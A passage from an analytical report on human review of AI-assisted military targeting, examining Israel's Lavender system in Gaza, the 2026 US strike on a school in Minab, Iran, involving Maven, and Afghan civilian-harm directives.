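| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.2 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 1.5 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 15 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 154 |

The military could not have spent five hours on each name, but it could have spent half an hour on every name and finished in about two weeks. It could also have planned for this workload. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who then commanded the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, imagined an army creating 1,500 new targets a day in wartime, according to Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*. Reviewing each of those targets for 30 minutes would require about 63 analysts working 12-hour shifts.

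A two-week delay would have been a military disadvantage, since ground troops were about to enter Gaza and would face some of these men. But a junior militant at home with his family is rarely as urgent a target as one who is firing at soldiers. B.'s figures also suggest that he wasn't short of time for this check. If he did 60 names a day, the voice checks took him 20 minutes in total, though he surely had other work. The source who defended the short checks also argued that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time, and that reason fits B.'s figures better than a shortage of time does.

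### What the Israeli military says

The Guardian published the same six testimonies, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) posted its full reply online. The IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources to give analysts up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It says the database is not a list of people the military may attack.

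In its reply, the military also says that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and any further limits in the military's own directives. It says staff must then assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and that it does not strike if the harm would be excessive. It argues that commanders should be judged by what they knew beforehand, and says that Hamas operates from homes, hospitals and schools. Abraham's sources agreed with part of this last point. The military also says that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and it rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It later told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm.

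Much of this describes what the rules require, so it could be accurate even if some officers skipped the checks. The denial that the military uses software to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science center described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to Abraham, who obtained a recording. The speaker stressed that people make the final decisions, and he did not use the name Lavender. But his account is better evidence than the denial because he was describing his own unit's work and spoke before the war, when he had no accusation to answer.

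In December 2024 the military went further and told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Superiors could only have done this if they knew what the analyst had relied on. Former officials told the Washington Post that reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander could still have asked, but one former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew.

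*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't settle this question without access to the systems. RUSI's analyst still judged from the available evidence that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### Can both accounts be true?

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the military's and the officers' accounts are mostly compatible. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an essay on the law blog Opinio Juris, he argues that the military is describing what its tools were designed to do, while the officers are describing how people used them. In his reconstruction, Lavender was a kind of specialized search engine that showed analysts people who matched chosen criteria. The analysts were supposed to investigate further, but in the first weeks of the war, staff began to treat a match as the result of an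 investigation.

Elliott supports this with the military's own announcements of 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said the responsible command had at most 50 lawyers, and Elliott guesses that ten of them were reviewing targets at any one time. He doubts that so few people could have reviewed the targets properly. At that rate, each target would get just under 17 minutes of one lawyer's time. That is little time to assess a building full of families, though it is 50 times as long as B.'s check.

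The calculation also covers the wrong weeks to test what the six officers said. The 3,600 strikes took place in the first few days of the war, when the air force was working through its prewar list. The army approved Lavender's lists for automatic use only about two weeks into the war. Officers and lawyers had normally already validated the prewar targets, but they could not have known who would be inside the buildings that October, so Elliott is right that each strike needed a new estimate of civilian harm.

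Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in the comments that armies don't need a lawyer to review every file, and often can't have one do so in a war on this scale. He called it "unsupportable" to infer a permissive culture from a shortage of lawyers. But his own experience makes the shortage look more serious. He wrote that in thousands of reviews he had very often noticed problems that a less specialized person would have missed, and had several times averted a strike that would have killed civilians. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on October 8, and that few of the targets can therefore have been too urgent for a proper review.

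Cox was also right that anonymous testimony should be treated with caution. Elliott's distinction between design and use is persuasive, but it only explains how both sides could be telling the truth and doesn't show that they are. His conclusion that the tools sped up Israel's "collective revenge" goes well beyond what the strike rate can prove.

### What later reporters found

The Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that other units required only that Lavender had listed him. This variation explains the conflicting accounts at least as well as Elliott's distinction does, because an officer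 in a careful unit could honestly deny practices that were routine in less careful ones.

Two people told the Washington Post that analysts originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the military cut this to one when the war began. If each source wrongly confirmed one civilian in five, independently of the other, the change could have let through five times as many of these errors. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Someone else familiar with the work thought halving the requirement was acceptable in wartime, but said that people "sometimes cut all the work."

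An officer described two errors he had caught to the Associated Press for its February 2025 investigation. In the first, the only incriminating evidence against several people was a spreadsheet attached to their files. It was titled "finals" in Arabic and was an exam list with at least 1,000 students' names. In the second, software confused the Arabic word for the grip of a grenade launcher with the identical word for "payment," which could have put people discussing money on a target list. The person responsible for checking the translation missed the mistake at first, and the officer noticed it only because he happened to be there.

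The source's account suggests that the lack of any duty to look at the raw intelligence mattered more than the 20-second length of the checks. An officer who opened the spreadsheet could presumably have recognized an exam list within a minute, but one who only listened for a man's voice would never have seen it. Even a 30-minute review might have missed it if the reviewer had seen only names and scores.

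Mimran told the Associated Press that up to 20 people once took a day or more to review a single airstrike, but that the military was now approving hundreds a week. He thought some reviewers might be lazy and others might be afraid of contradicting the machine and being wrong. In experiments, people gave a machine's advice about as much weight as a person's, but none of those participants risked blame for disagreeing. Elliott reports Mimran as saying that lawyers and commanders sometimes sent back targets the software had proposed, but neither man says how many.

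Some parts of the story have much better support than others.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Software scored people by how likely they were to be militants | Abraham's sources, the 2023 lecture, three people who spoke to the Washington Post and an officer who spoke to the Associated Press; the military denies it |
| Some officers accepted a listing without other evidence | Abraham's sources, three officers who spoke to the Times and one soldier who spoke to the Washington Post; the military says this was never policy |
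| Sex was sometimes the only check | Abraham's sources and one person who spoke to the Washington Post |
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Four of Abraham's six sources |
| About 10% of names were wrong | Abraham's sources only |
| The military cut the required human sources from two to one | Two people who spoke to the Washington Post |
| Officers lowered the cut-off when targets ran short | B. |
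| A check took 20 seconds | B. |

The 20-second check is the most famous detail in the table but one of the weakest, because it comes from a single source, B. Later articles often treat 20 seconds as the normal length of a check, and even +972 Magazine has since attributed the figure to "intelligence officers" in the plural. B. is probably telling the truth about his own work, since he has little reason to invent something so unflattering. But the shortest vetting time the Washington Post reported was three minutes. Different rows may also share sources, because the same person could have spoken anonymously to more than one reporter.

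### How casualty limits changed the review

A reviewer can refuse only proposals that break a rule, and the Israeli military relaxed the rules within hours of the Hamas attack. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk up to five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more. Kingsley and colleagues at the Times report that at 1 p.m. on October 7, the military's leaders authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. The reporters verified the order with officers familiar with it. Two of Abraham's sources had earlier put the limit for junior militants at 15 and 20. The military acknowledges that it changed its rules but says it has always complied with the law.

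Suppose an officer reviews five proposed strikes, with estimates of 3, 8, 12, 18 and 40 civilian deaths. If the limit is five deaths per strike, the officer has to stop four of them or send them to someone more senior. Raising the limit to 20 reduces that number to one, even though the reviewer, the time and the evidence are the same.

B.'s experience suggests that the limits affected what officers approved. He said the limit in his unit fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" because a whole family at home now exceeded it. The limit later rose again. B. called himself a stamp of approval when checking identities, but he was also part of a review that stopped strikes while it had a strict rule to apply.

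A limit works only if the estimate is roughly right. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that officers routinely used a simple model, which compared phone use in each of 620 sectors of Gaza with prewar levels and assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its neighborhood:

expected civilians = prewar residents × share of the sector's residents who seem to remain

On November 16, 2023, the military struck a three-story house on the edge of Gaza City while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If a quarter of the sector's residents had appeared to remain, the model would have predicted four people in the house. Two surviving brothers say 52 were inside, because relatives had moved in for shelter, and at least 42 died. The Times did not learn what estimate the officers used, but four would have been far below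 the limit and 52 far above it. When families crowd together, a model like this can be wrong across a whole area at once, and phone networks were often down as well. Starting that November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model.

Officers had little chance of discovering such errors afterward because, according to 11 officers, the military rarely counted the civilians it had killed. Abraham's sources said the military had dropped its usual check after strikes on junior militants, so nobody learned whether the target was dead. Without such feedback, reviewers can't tell good estimates from bad ones or learn when to distrust the software.

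In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, the anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend draws on this history to argue that people were responsible for the destruction because they set the criteria for who could be a target and decided how many civilians could die with him. The dates support her, since the order allowing 20 deaths came about two weeks before the approval of Lavender's lists and the software can't have caused it. She quotes the technology journalist Brian Merchant, who says the problem is "what the AI lets militaries do."

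Merchant's remark also points to a limit of her argument. B. said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior militants and didn't know who they were. Without software to name them, officers could have used their new authority against far fewer people. The policy and the software each made the other more deadly, so the human decisions are only part of the explanation.

Goodfriend's argument implies that better identity checks could leave most civilian deaths unprevented. Suppose the military attacks 1,000 listed people at home, 100 of them are not militants, and each strike kills five civilians besides the target. In total, 5,100 civilians would die, including the 100 misidentified people. A perfect identity check would prevent 100 strikes and save 600 civilians, or about 12%. The other 4,500 would die in strikes that the rules allowed, on men the software had correctly identified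 as militants.

In November 2023 the military began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January 2024 it required this permission for nearly all strikes that would endanger more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that would endanger ten or fewer.

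## Why did review miss the school in Minab?

The best-documented American case concerns a building that had been in a military database for years, whereas most of the disputed targets in Gaza were people whom software had listed during the war. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a pharmacy beside it in the southern city of Minab, according to Airwars (2026). US forces were attacking a neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

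It was a school day, and hundreds of children were probably in the building when teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran. The teachers called parents to pick up their children early, but some children were still waiting when the missiles hit, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

Airwars, which has made the most careful count of the dead, identified 157 people: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It put the total at 157 to 168. Reports of the Iranian state media toll differ. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as 168 children and 14 adults. The Associated Press gives it as 168 people in all, which would match the top of Airwars' range. A letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026)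 published, also in July, cites at least 175 deaths.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," and conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. According to Cohen's sources, the military's damage assessment had pointed to the United States within a week.

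Almost everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that a general from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, but that the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. Bloomberg published the fullest account of the inquiry in September, citing officials who took part in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account in a newsletter hostile to the administration. The summary lists overreliance on AI as one of three failures, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, so the headline overstates the findings.

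### How the entry went out of date

The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg reported that the walls were finished in 2017 and that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.

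An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the people who developed targets never saw the note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting. A US official gave the Associated Press much the same account. It is unclear whether the analyst also asked the organization responsible for the official entry to correct it.

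That entry was in the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

Staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school, but nobody updated its entry. Repeated misses would be expected if each reviewer compared the target with the same old entry, as American reviewers did before the Belgrade embassy bombing.

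Reviewers might have been able to identify the school without newer pictures. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had been up for about three years and the playground markings were already visible from space. A reviewer who asked what the building in that image was might have recognized a school, but could have missed it by assuming the building was part of a naval base and checking only the coordinates.

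Officials also gave conflicting accounts of what the building was thought to be. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a March report in which one person said the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. A second person knew of an arms depot in the area but couldn't say whether the missile had hit the school by mistake. A third recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list." Later reports mostly describe an outdated entry for a naval base. The second person's uncertainty still matters, because a missile that misses its target is a different kind of error from one that hits the building planners chose. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings in the compound, which suggests a planned attack on the whole site.

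In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. The missiles might explain why the base was a target, but their presence would not by itself make the school a lawful target. If planners had known about both the school and the missiles, they would have had to estimate how many children an attack on the base might kill. Attacking at a different hour might have saved many of them.

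### The warnings before the war

The Belgrade reviewers had no reason to suspect their database. In the Minab case, however, three sources told CNN in July 2026 that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency," because they did not want to delay the target lists.

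*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, adds that both the old database and MARS indicated that staff had to update the Iranian entries before using them. Pentagon leaders were pressing Central Command for targets, and analysts had time to update only some of the records. They began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. According to the Turkish news outlet Harici, fixed sites were a lower priority, so nobody updated the record for the site near the school. An image from December 2025, two months before the strike, showed people playing in the schoolyard.

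Analysts had good reason to work in this order, because a mobile launcher can fire at American troops and may have moved since the day before. But the order did not help them find the entries most likely to be wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also traditionally paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles and to countries such as China, but Trump made the navy a top priority of the war, according to The New York Times (2026). The base in Minab therefore became an important target before anyone had updated records that had been neglected for years.

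The meaning of "bypassed" is less clear. A commander might have read the warning on the Minab record and approved the strike anyway, or might have approved hundreds of targets together, knowing that many were out of date. The published descriptions fit the second possibility better because they refer to warnings about the target list as a whole. Approving targets that way would still be a serious decision.

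A warning on hundreds of entries is easy to ignore because most of the entries are probably right. Suppose 400 of 1,000 entries carry a warning and 5% of those are badly wrong. Each has a 95% chance of being fine, but a commander who ignores all 400 warnings will attack 20 wrong places. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare each entry with a recent image, checking all 400 takes 200 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 17 analysts.

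Central Command may not have had 17 analysts to spare in the last days before a war, though the United States had chosen when to start it. In that case, Central Command could have left the 400 sites off the first day's list and attacked the other 600. Commanders had an argument for hitting a naval base early, since boats can leave and Minab is only about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, but that argument is much weaker for a building whose purpose nobody had confirmed in years.

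Nobody has reported how many other targets had the same problem. According to Xinhua's summary, analysts had not updated many low-priority entries, some of which contained ten-year-old information.

### The civilian harm staff

The Pentagon had offices that might have caught the mistake. They expanded under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, but Defense Secretary Hegseth cut them heavily. ProPublica reports that about 90% of this work is gone and that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg gives the same numbers and reports that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

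The Pentagon later refilled "a handful" of the Central Command posts to help with the Iran campaign. ProPublica does not make clear whether the new staff arrived before February 28, so the team may have had more than one member that day. As a rough calculation, if each target took ten minutes to review, ten people could divide up 1,000 targets and finish in about 17 hours, while one person working 12-hour days would need about two weeks.

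The cuts also stopped work on the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that the center had been updating them. Losing that work seems more relevant to Minab than losing the people who assess harm after a strike. If the school had been on an up-to-date list, simply comparing coordinates should have flagged it before anyone needed to study an image.

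The cuts probably removed a chance of catching the error, but nobody can say how good that chance was. A former Pentagon official went too far in telling the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The building had been a school for years before Hegseth took office, and the larger staff in place before the cuts had not corrected the entry. Bryant said it was well known, while he worked at the Pentagon, that the list was out of date.

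### Did AI cause the mistake?

The school was labeled a naval base because of a years-old entry in a database that people maintained by hand, not because of software. Outdated entries also caused problems before the military used current AI. According to The Decoder, some target data in the Syria campaign in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. AI could still have contributed to the strike by putting the building on the first day's list, speeding up the work so much that nobody checked it, or giving staff the impression that a check had taken place.

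Evidence for the first of these is thin. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role, in which Claude only helps Maven and other software identify points of interest. Neither report shows that Maven or Claude picked out the building in Minab. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists" of verified targets, so planners may have chosen the site long before the final days, though software could still have moved it up the list.

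The argument about speed is stronger. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. In remarks that Democracy Now! replayed, Palantir executive Shyam Sankar advertised an even bigger reduction in work. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning roughly 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks in the Iran war.

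Taken literally, Sankar's figures mean that planners in 2003 spent between one and three working weeks on each target. The one planner in 2026, working 12 hours a day without a day off, would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was selling a product, and his comparison covers planning, which may not include vetting by other agencies. But if the figures are even roughly right, a planner would hardly have had time to open a recent picture of each site.

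Without Maven, the military might therefore have attacked fewer places on the first day and left out some lower-priority targets, perhaps including the base in Minab. This is the most plausible way AI made the strike more likely, even if all the software worked as intended. The effect depends on what commanders did with the time they saved. They could have used it to check old entries, but they used it to attack more targets.

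The claim about false reassurance comes from the same inquiry. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. If so, they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, which is the form of automation bias that the experiments did not test.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies," and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the investigators' account. If Maven had no function for finding outdated entries, the software did not malfunction, and staff were wrong to rely on it for that. It is still unclear why they did. They might have wrongly assumed that a system that handled so much else did this too, or the military's training might have misled them.

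O'Connor reports that former officials also think the systems mostly worked as programmed, while their users couldn't keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that reviewers have an "exceedingly small" window to check the intelligence. He added that because software combines so much of the intelligence, a design flaw can cause outsized problems.

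The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that human commanders decide on every strike. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive also said that a human makes the final decision, but admitted that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets. These statements are probably true, but they establish only who had the authority to decide. A commander can make the final decision on a software-ranked list after a review that lasts minutes, while knowing very little about any building on it.

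Maven's records from the last days of February could resolve most of these questions. They should show when the building joined the list, whether software ranked it, who opened its file and for how long. The most important detail is whether the databases' warnings appeared on Maven's screens. Maven combines many sources into one view, so a warning in the original record could have been lost. If staff saw the warning in Maven and went ahead, people are mostly to blame. If Maven showed the entry without its warning, the software gave its users a false picture, even if Palantir is right that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

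CNN's sources say that senior commanders knew about the warnings, which counts against a purely technical explanation. But a commander's general knowledge that the list was old would not have helped an analyst looking at a single entry that showed no warning. Both the decision to go ahead and the design of the display could have contributed.

### Which of the five conditions failed?

The reviewers seem to have been short of time only at the end, when they had more than 1,000 targets to review in a day and minutes for each one. But the building had stood in the same place for at least 13 years, and evidence that it was a school had been visible for most of that time. Regular checks in peacetime could have identified the school before February 27. An extra hour that day would have helped only if someone had spent it on the school's entry.

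There was plenty of independent information, and much of it was not secret. The 2019 note was in a government system, and the playground was visible in commercial satellite images. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare entries with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The reviewers had no link to this information, but the warnings gave them a reason to look for it.

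The evidence about the reviewers' competence is mixed. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. But somebody recognized the school in 2019, so the military employed at least one person who could. Too few such people may have been looking at Iranian naval sites.

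Commanders had the authority to remove the building from the target list or postpone the strike. Less is known about the analysts who saw the warnings. Commanders could bypass the warnings, so stopping the strike required someone to argue for a delay while Pentagon leaders were asking for more targets. If a warning had blocked a target until someone confirmed the entry, an analyst could have stopped the strike by leaving the entry unconfirmed.

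Most clearly, then, commanders lacked a reason to use that authority. They were under immediate pressure to deliver a long list, and each outdated entry was likely to be harmless. Shanahan said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Just Security treats verification as a legal matter too, since the base was a lawful target and the main dispute is about the school building. But commanders can easily neglect this duty for a single target when it applies to all of them.

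Minab is thus good evidence that information and incentives matter, and weaker evidence that the other conditions do. It also suggests that the conditions depend on each other. Commanders could give each target more time only by attacking fewer targets, and the pressure they were under discouraged that.

Vetting by outside agencies is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this vetting for the first day of a campaign. If Central Command did request it, several agencies presumably approved a school as a naval site. That would be more worrying than a skipped check, because the full procedure would have failed.

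### What has the military learned?

A military can improve its reviews after a mistake only if its reviewers learn what went wrong. After a notable strike, analysts normally carry out a damage assessment in three stages. The first two cover questions such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. For the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually studies all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources say nobody had ordered this third stage for Minab by early July.

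They suspect a political motive. In 2025, a third-stage assessment by the agency contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. But a US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies that might share the blame should not investigate themselves. The official also attributed the delay since April to failures that went back years and involved several layers of review.

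There is good reason for an independent inquiry, because armed forces so often investigate their own mistakes. But that does not explain why Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews had revealed while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Investigators can warn colleagues that the entries for fixed sites are unreliable without naming witnesses. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards."

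By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had responded to the strike with dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

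These changes directly address the failure in Minab. A program that compares old entries with recent public images does not get tired, and it could check thousands of sites before a war begins. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so these changes are a welcome exception. Palantir says the new functions can find errors "that human review missed."

Maven still cannot correct the official database. If Maven flags a school and the planners remove it from their list, the old entry remains until the responsible organization changes it. Another command, or a planner who does not use Maven, could later start from the same record. The analyst in 2019 also put a correct observation into a system not connected to the database. The new flags will be more useful than that note only if somebody has the job of passing them on.

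The changes may also make staff rely on Maven more. Some of them reportedly expected it to catch stale intelligence when it could not. Now that it sometimes can, they will have better grounds for assuming that an unflagged target is safe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, Maven flags 16 of the 20, and people checking carefully on their own catch half of the errors they face.

| How staff use Maven's flags | Wrong proposals approved |
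|---|---|
| They have no flags and check everything themselves | 10 |
| They act on the flags and check the rest as carefully as before | 2 |
| They act on the flags and check nothing else | 4 |
| They bypass the flags and check nothing else | 20 |

In this example, staff who rely completely on the flags still do better than careful staff without them, so more reliance is not necessarily a mistake. It becomes one if Maven catches fewer errors than people would have, or if commanders ignore its flags. The last row is the most troubling because it combines trust in the software with the kind of decision commanders reportedly made in February.

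False alarms would make that combination more likely. If Maven also flags 10% of the 980 correct proposals, staff will get 98 false alarms along with the 16 correct flags. Only about one flag in seven will then point to a mistake, and a commander in a hurry may again see the warnings as an obstacle. The military has not said how often the new functions are right, or whether someone must resolve a flag before a strike.

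Central Command could run the updated software on its target list from February to see whether it flags the school. It very likely would, since its makers knew about Minab when they designed the changes. Flagging the school would therefore be weak evidence that the software can find other errors. Running it on all 13,000 targets from the first 38 days of the war would be a better test. If analysts then investigated the flagged sites and a random sample of the rest, they could estimate how often Maven is right and might find mistakes that nobody has reported.

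## Which changes have made review catch more errors?

The longest public record of an armed force trying to harm fewer civilians comes from Afghanistan. Commanders of the NATO-led coalition there, the International Security Assistance Force, repeatedly rewrote their orders on when troops could use force. The coalition harmed fewer civilians after 2009, but some of the improvement probably came from attacking less readily rather than from catching more wrong proposals.

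### The Afghan directives

The orders, called tactical directives, are mostly classified. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military during the war, judged in *Improving Lethal Action* (2014) that the 2007 and 2008 versions had a negligible effect. The coalition had no reliable casualty counts before 2009, so this judgment is less certain than his later findings.

In July 2009, General McChrystal issued a new directive telling leaders to "scrutinize and limit" air support against homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. He accepted that restraint would put troops at some risk. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) quotes the released passages. According to Lewis, the directive's text differed little from earlier versions, but this time commanders at every level stressed it.

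General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, gave protecting civilians and protecting soldiers equal moral weight, and he forbade subordinates to add their own restrictions. His directive also drew on studies of past incidents, and Lewis credits it with the biggest improvement. Lewis's team had found a shortcoming that four earlier versions of the directive had left uncorrected. The shortcoming is still classified, so outsiders can't tell whether correcting it improved review or just ruled out some strikes.

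Lewis describes one lesson openly. The coalition's guidance on air strikes focused on residential compounds until 2010, but the strikes on the Uruzgan convoy and on the tankers near Kunduz killed many people outside compounds. The coalition then paid more attention to other kinds of target.

Petraeus gave figures in Defense One (2016). Christopher Kolenda, a former Army officer who advised three of the coalition's commanders, gave other figures in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (War on the Rocks).

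| Period | What fell | Size of the fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year after McChrystal's directive | Civilian casualties caused by coalition and Afghan government forces | 28% | Felter and Shapiro |
| Year after McChrystal's directive | Civilian deaths from air attacks | More than a third | Felter and Shapiro |
| Within 2009 | Coalition-caused casualties per combat incident | About half, from 0.04 to 0.02 | Felter and Shapiro |
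| 2010 to 2012 | Coalition-caused civilian casualties | 41% | Defense One |
| By 2012 | Coalition-caused civilian deaths | 69% | War on the Rocks |

### Fewer strikes or better review?

Lewis points out that casualty totals can mislead. If casualties fall by 10% while operations fall by 50%, the average operation causes 80% more casualties. That does not appear to have happened in Afghanistan. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* notes that casualties fell through 2013 while the coalition's troop numbers and pace of operations rose.

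But a combat incident is a fight, and troops may call for several air strikes in a fight or none. For deaths from the air:

civilian deaths per fight = air strikes per fight × civilian deaths per air strike

If troops called for half as many strikes, deaths per fight would halve even if reviewers missed the same share of errors as before. McChrystal had asked for this kind of restraint. Felter and Shapiro describe Army Rangers who were taking fire from a thick-walled compound and had one man seriously wounded. The Rangers asked for a helicopter missile strike, but their superiors refused and told them to withdraw. The refusal may have saved people inside, but it didn't correct a mistake about the target, since someone in the compound was shooting at the Rangers.

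*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the US military's lessons-learned office, reports that when an air strike did harm civilians, it harmed fewer of them on average than before. Fewer strikes alone would not explain this, because canceling strikes at random would have left the average about the same. Commanders must therefore have changed which places they struck or how they struck them, perhaps by avoiding crowded compounds or using smaller weapons.

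Better target identification may have contributed less. Lewis wrote in 2013 that mistaking civilians for fighters was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, yet the military had put more effort into limiting the damage around real targets. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of them to misidentification.

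Felter and Shapiro date the fall in casualties per incident from late May 2009, more than a month before McChrystal signed his directive. This timing makes it harder to credit the directive's wording, and it fits Lewis's view that emphasis from senior officers mattered more than the text. But the timing may be partly an artifact of averaging. A strike at Bala Baluk in early May killed many civilians, and the graph shows a four-week average, so the line would have dropped about a month later whatever commanders did.

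### What restraint cost the coalition

The lessons-learned study found no apparent harm to missions and no increase in the coalition's own casualties. Kolenda calculated that the rate of troop deaths in ground fights was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006. Lewis reports that special operations forces harmed fewer civilians and succeeded in more of their missions after they changed their methods. He explains that watching a target for longer helps with both, since a strike on the wrong person also misses the intended target. The explanation is plausible, but his chart of the relationship has no numbers.

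Many soldiers disagreed, including a British sergeant in Helmand who complained that "we are not allowed to shoot back." Felter and Shapiro accept that the restrictions also protected Taliban fighters who later killed civilians. Average casualties can stay flat even if some soldiers die because of the restrictions, as long as better intelligence prevents a similar number of deaths.

Most of the people who judged the reforms had also worked on them. Lewis belonged to the team whose advice Petraeus adopted. Felter led an advisory team for the coalition, and Kolenda had drafted McChrystal's assessment of the war. They knew the classified data, as few outsiders did, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same finding from people with no stake in the result.

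### Learning from past strikes

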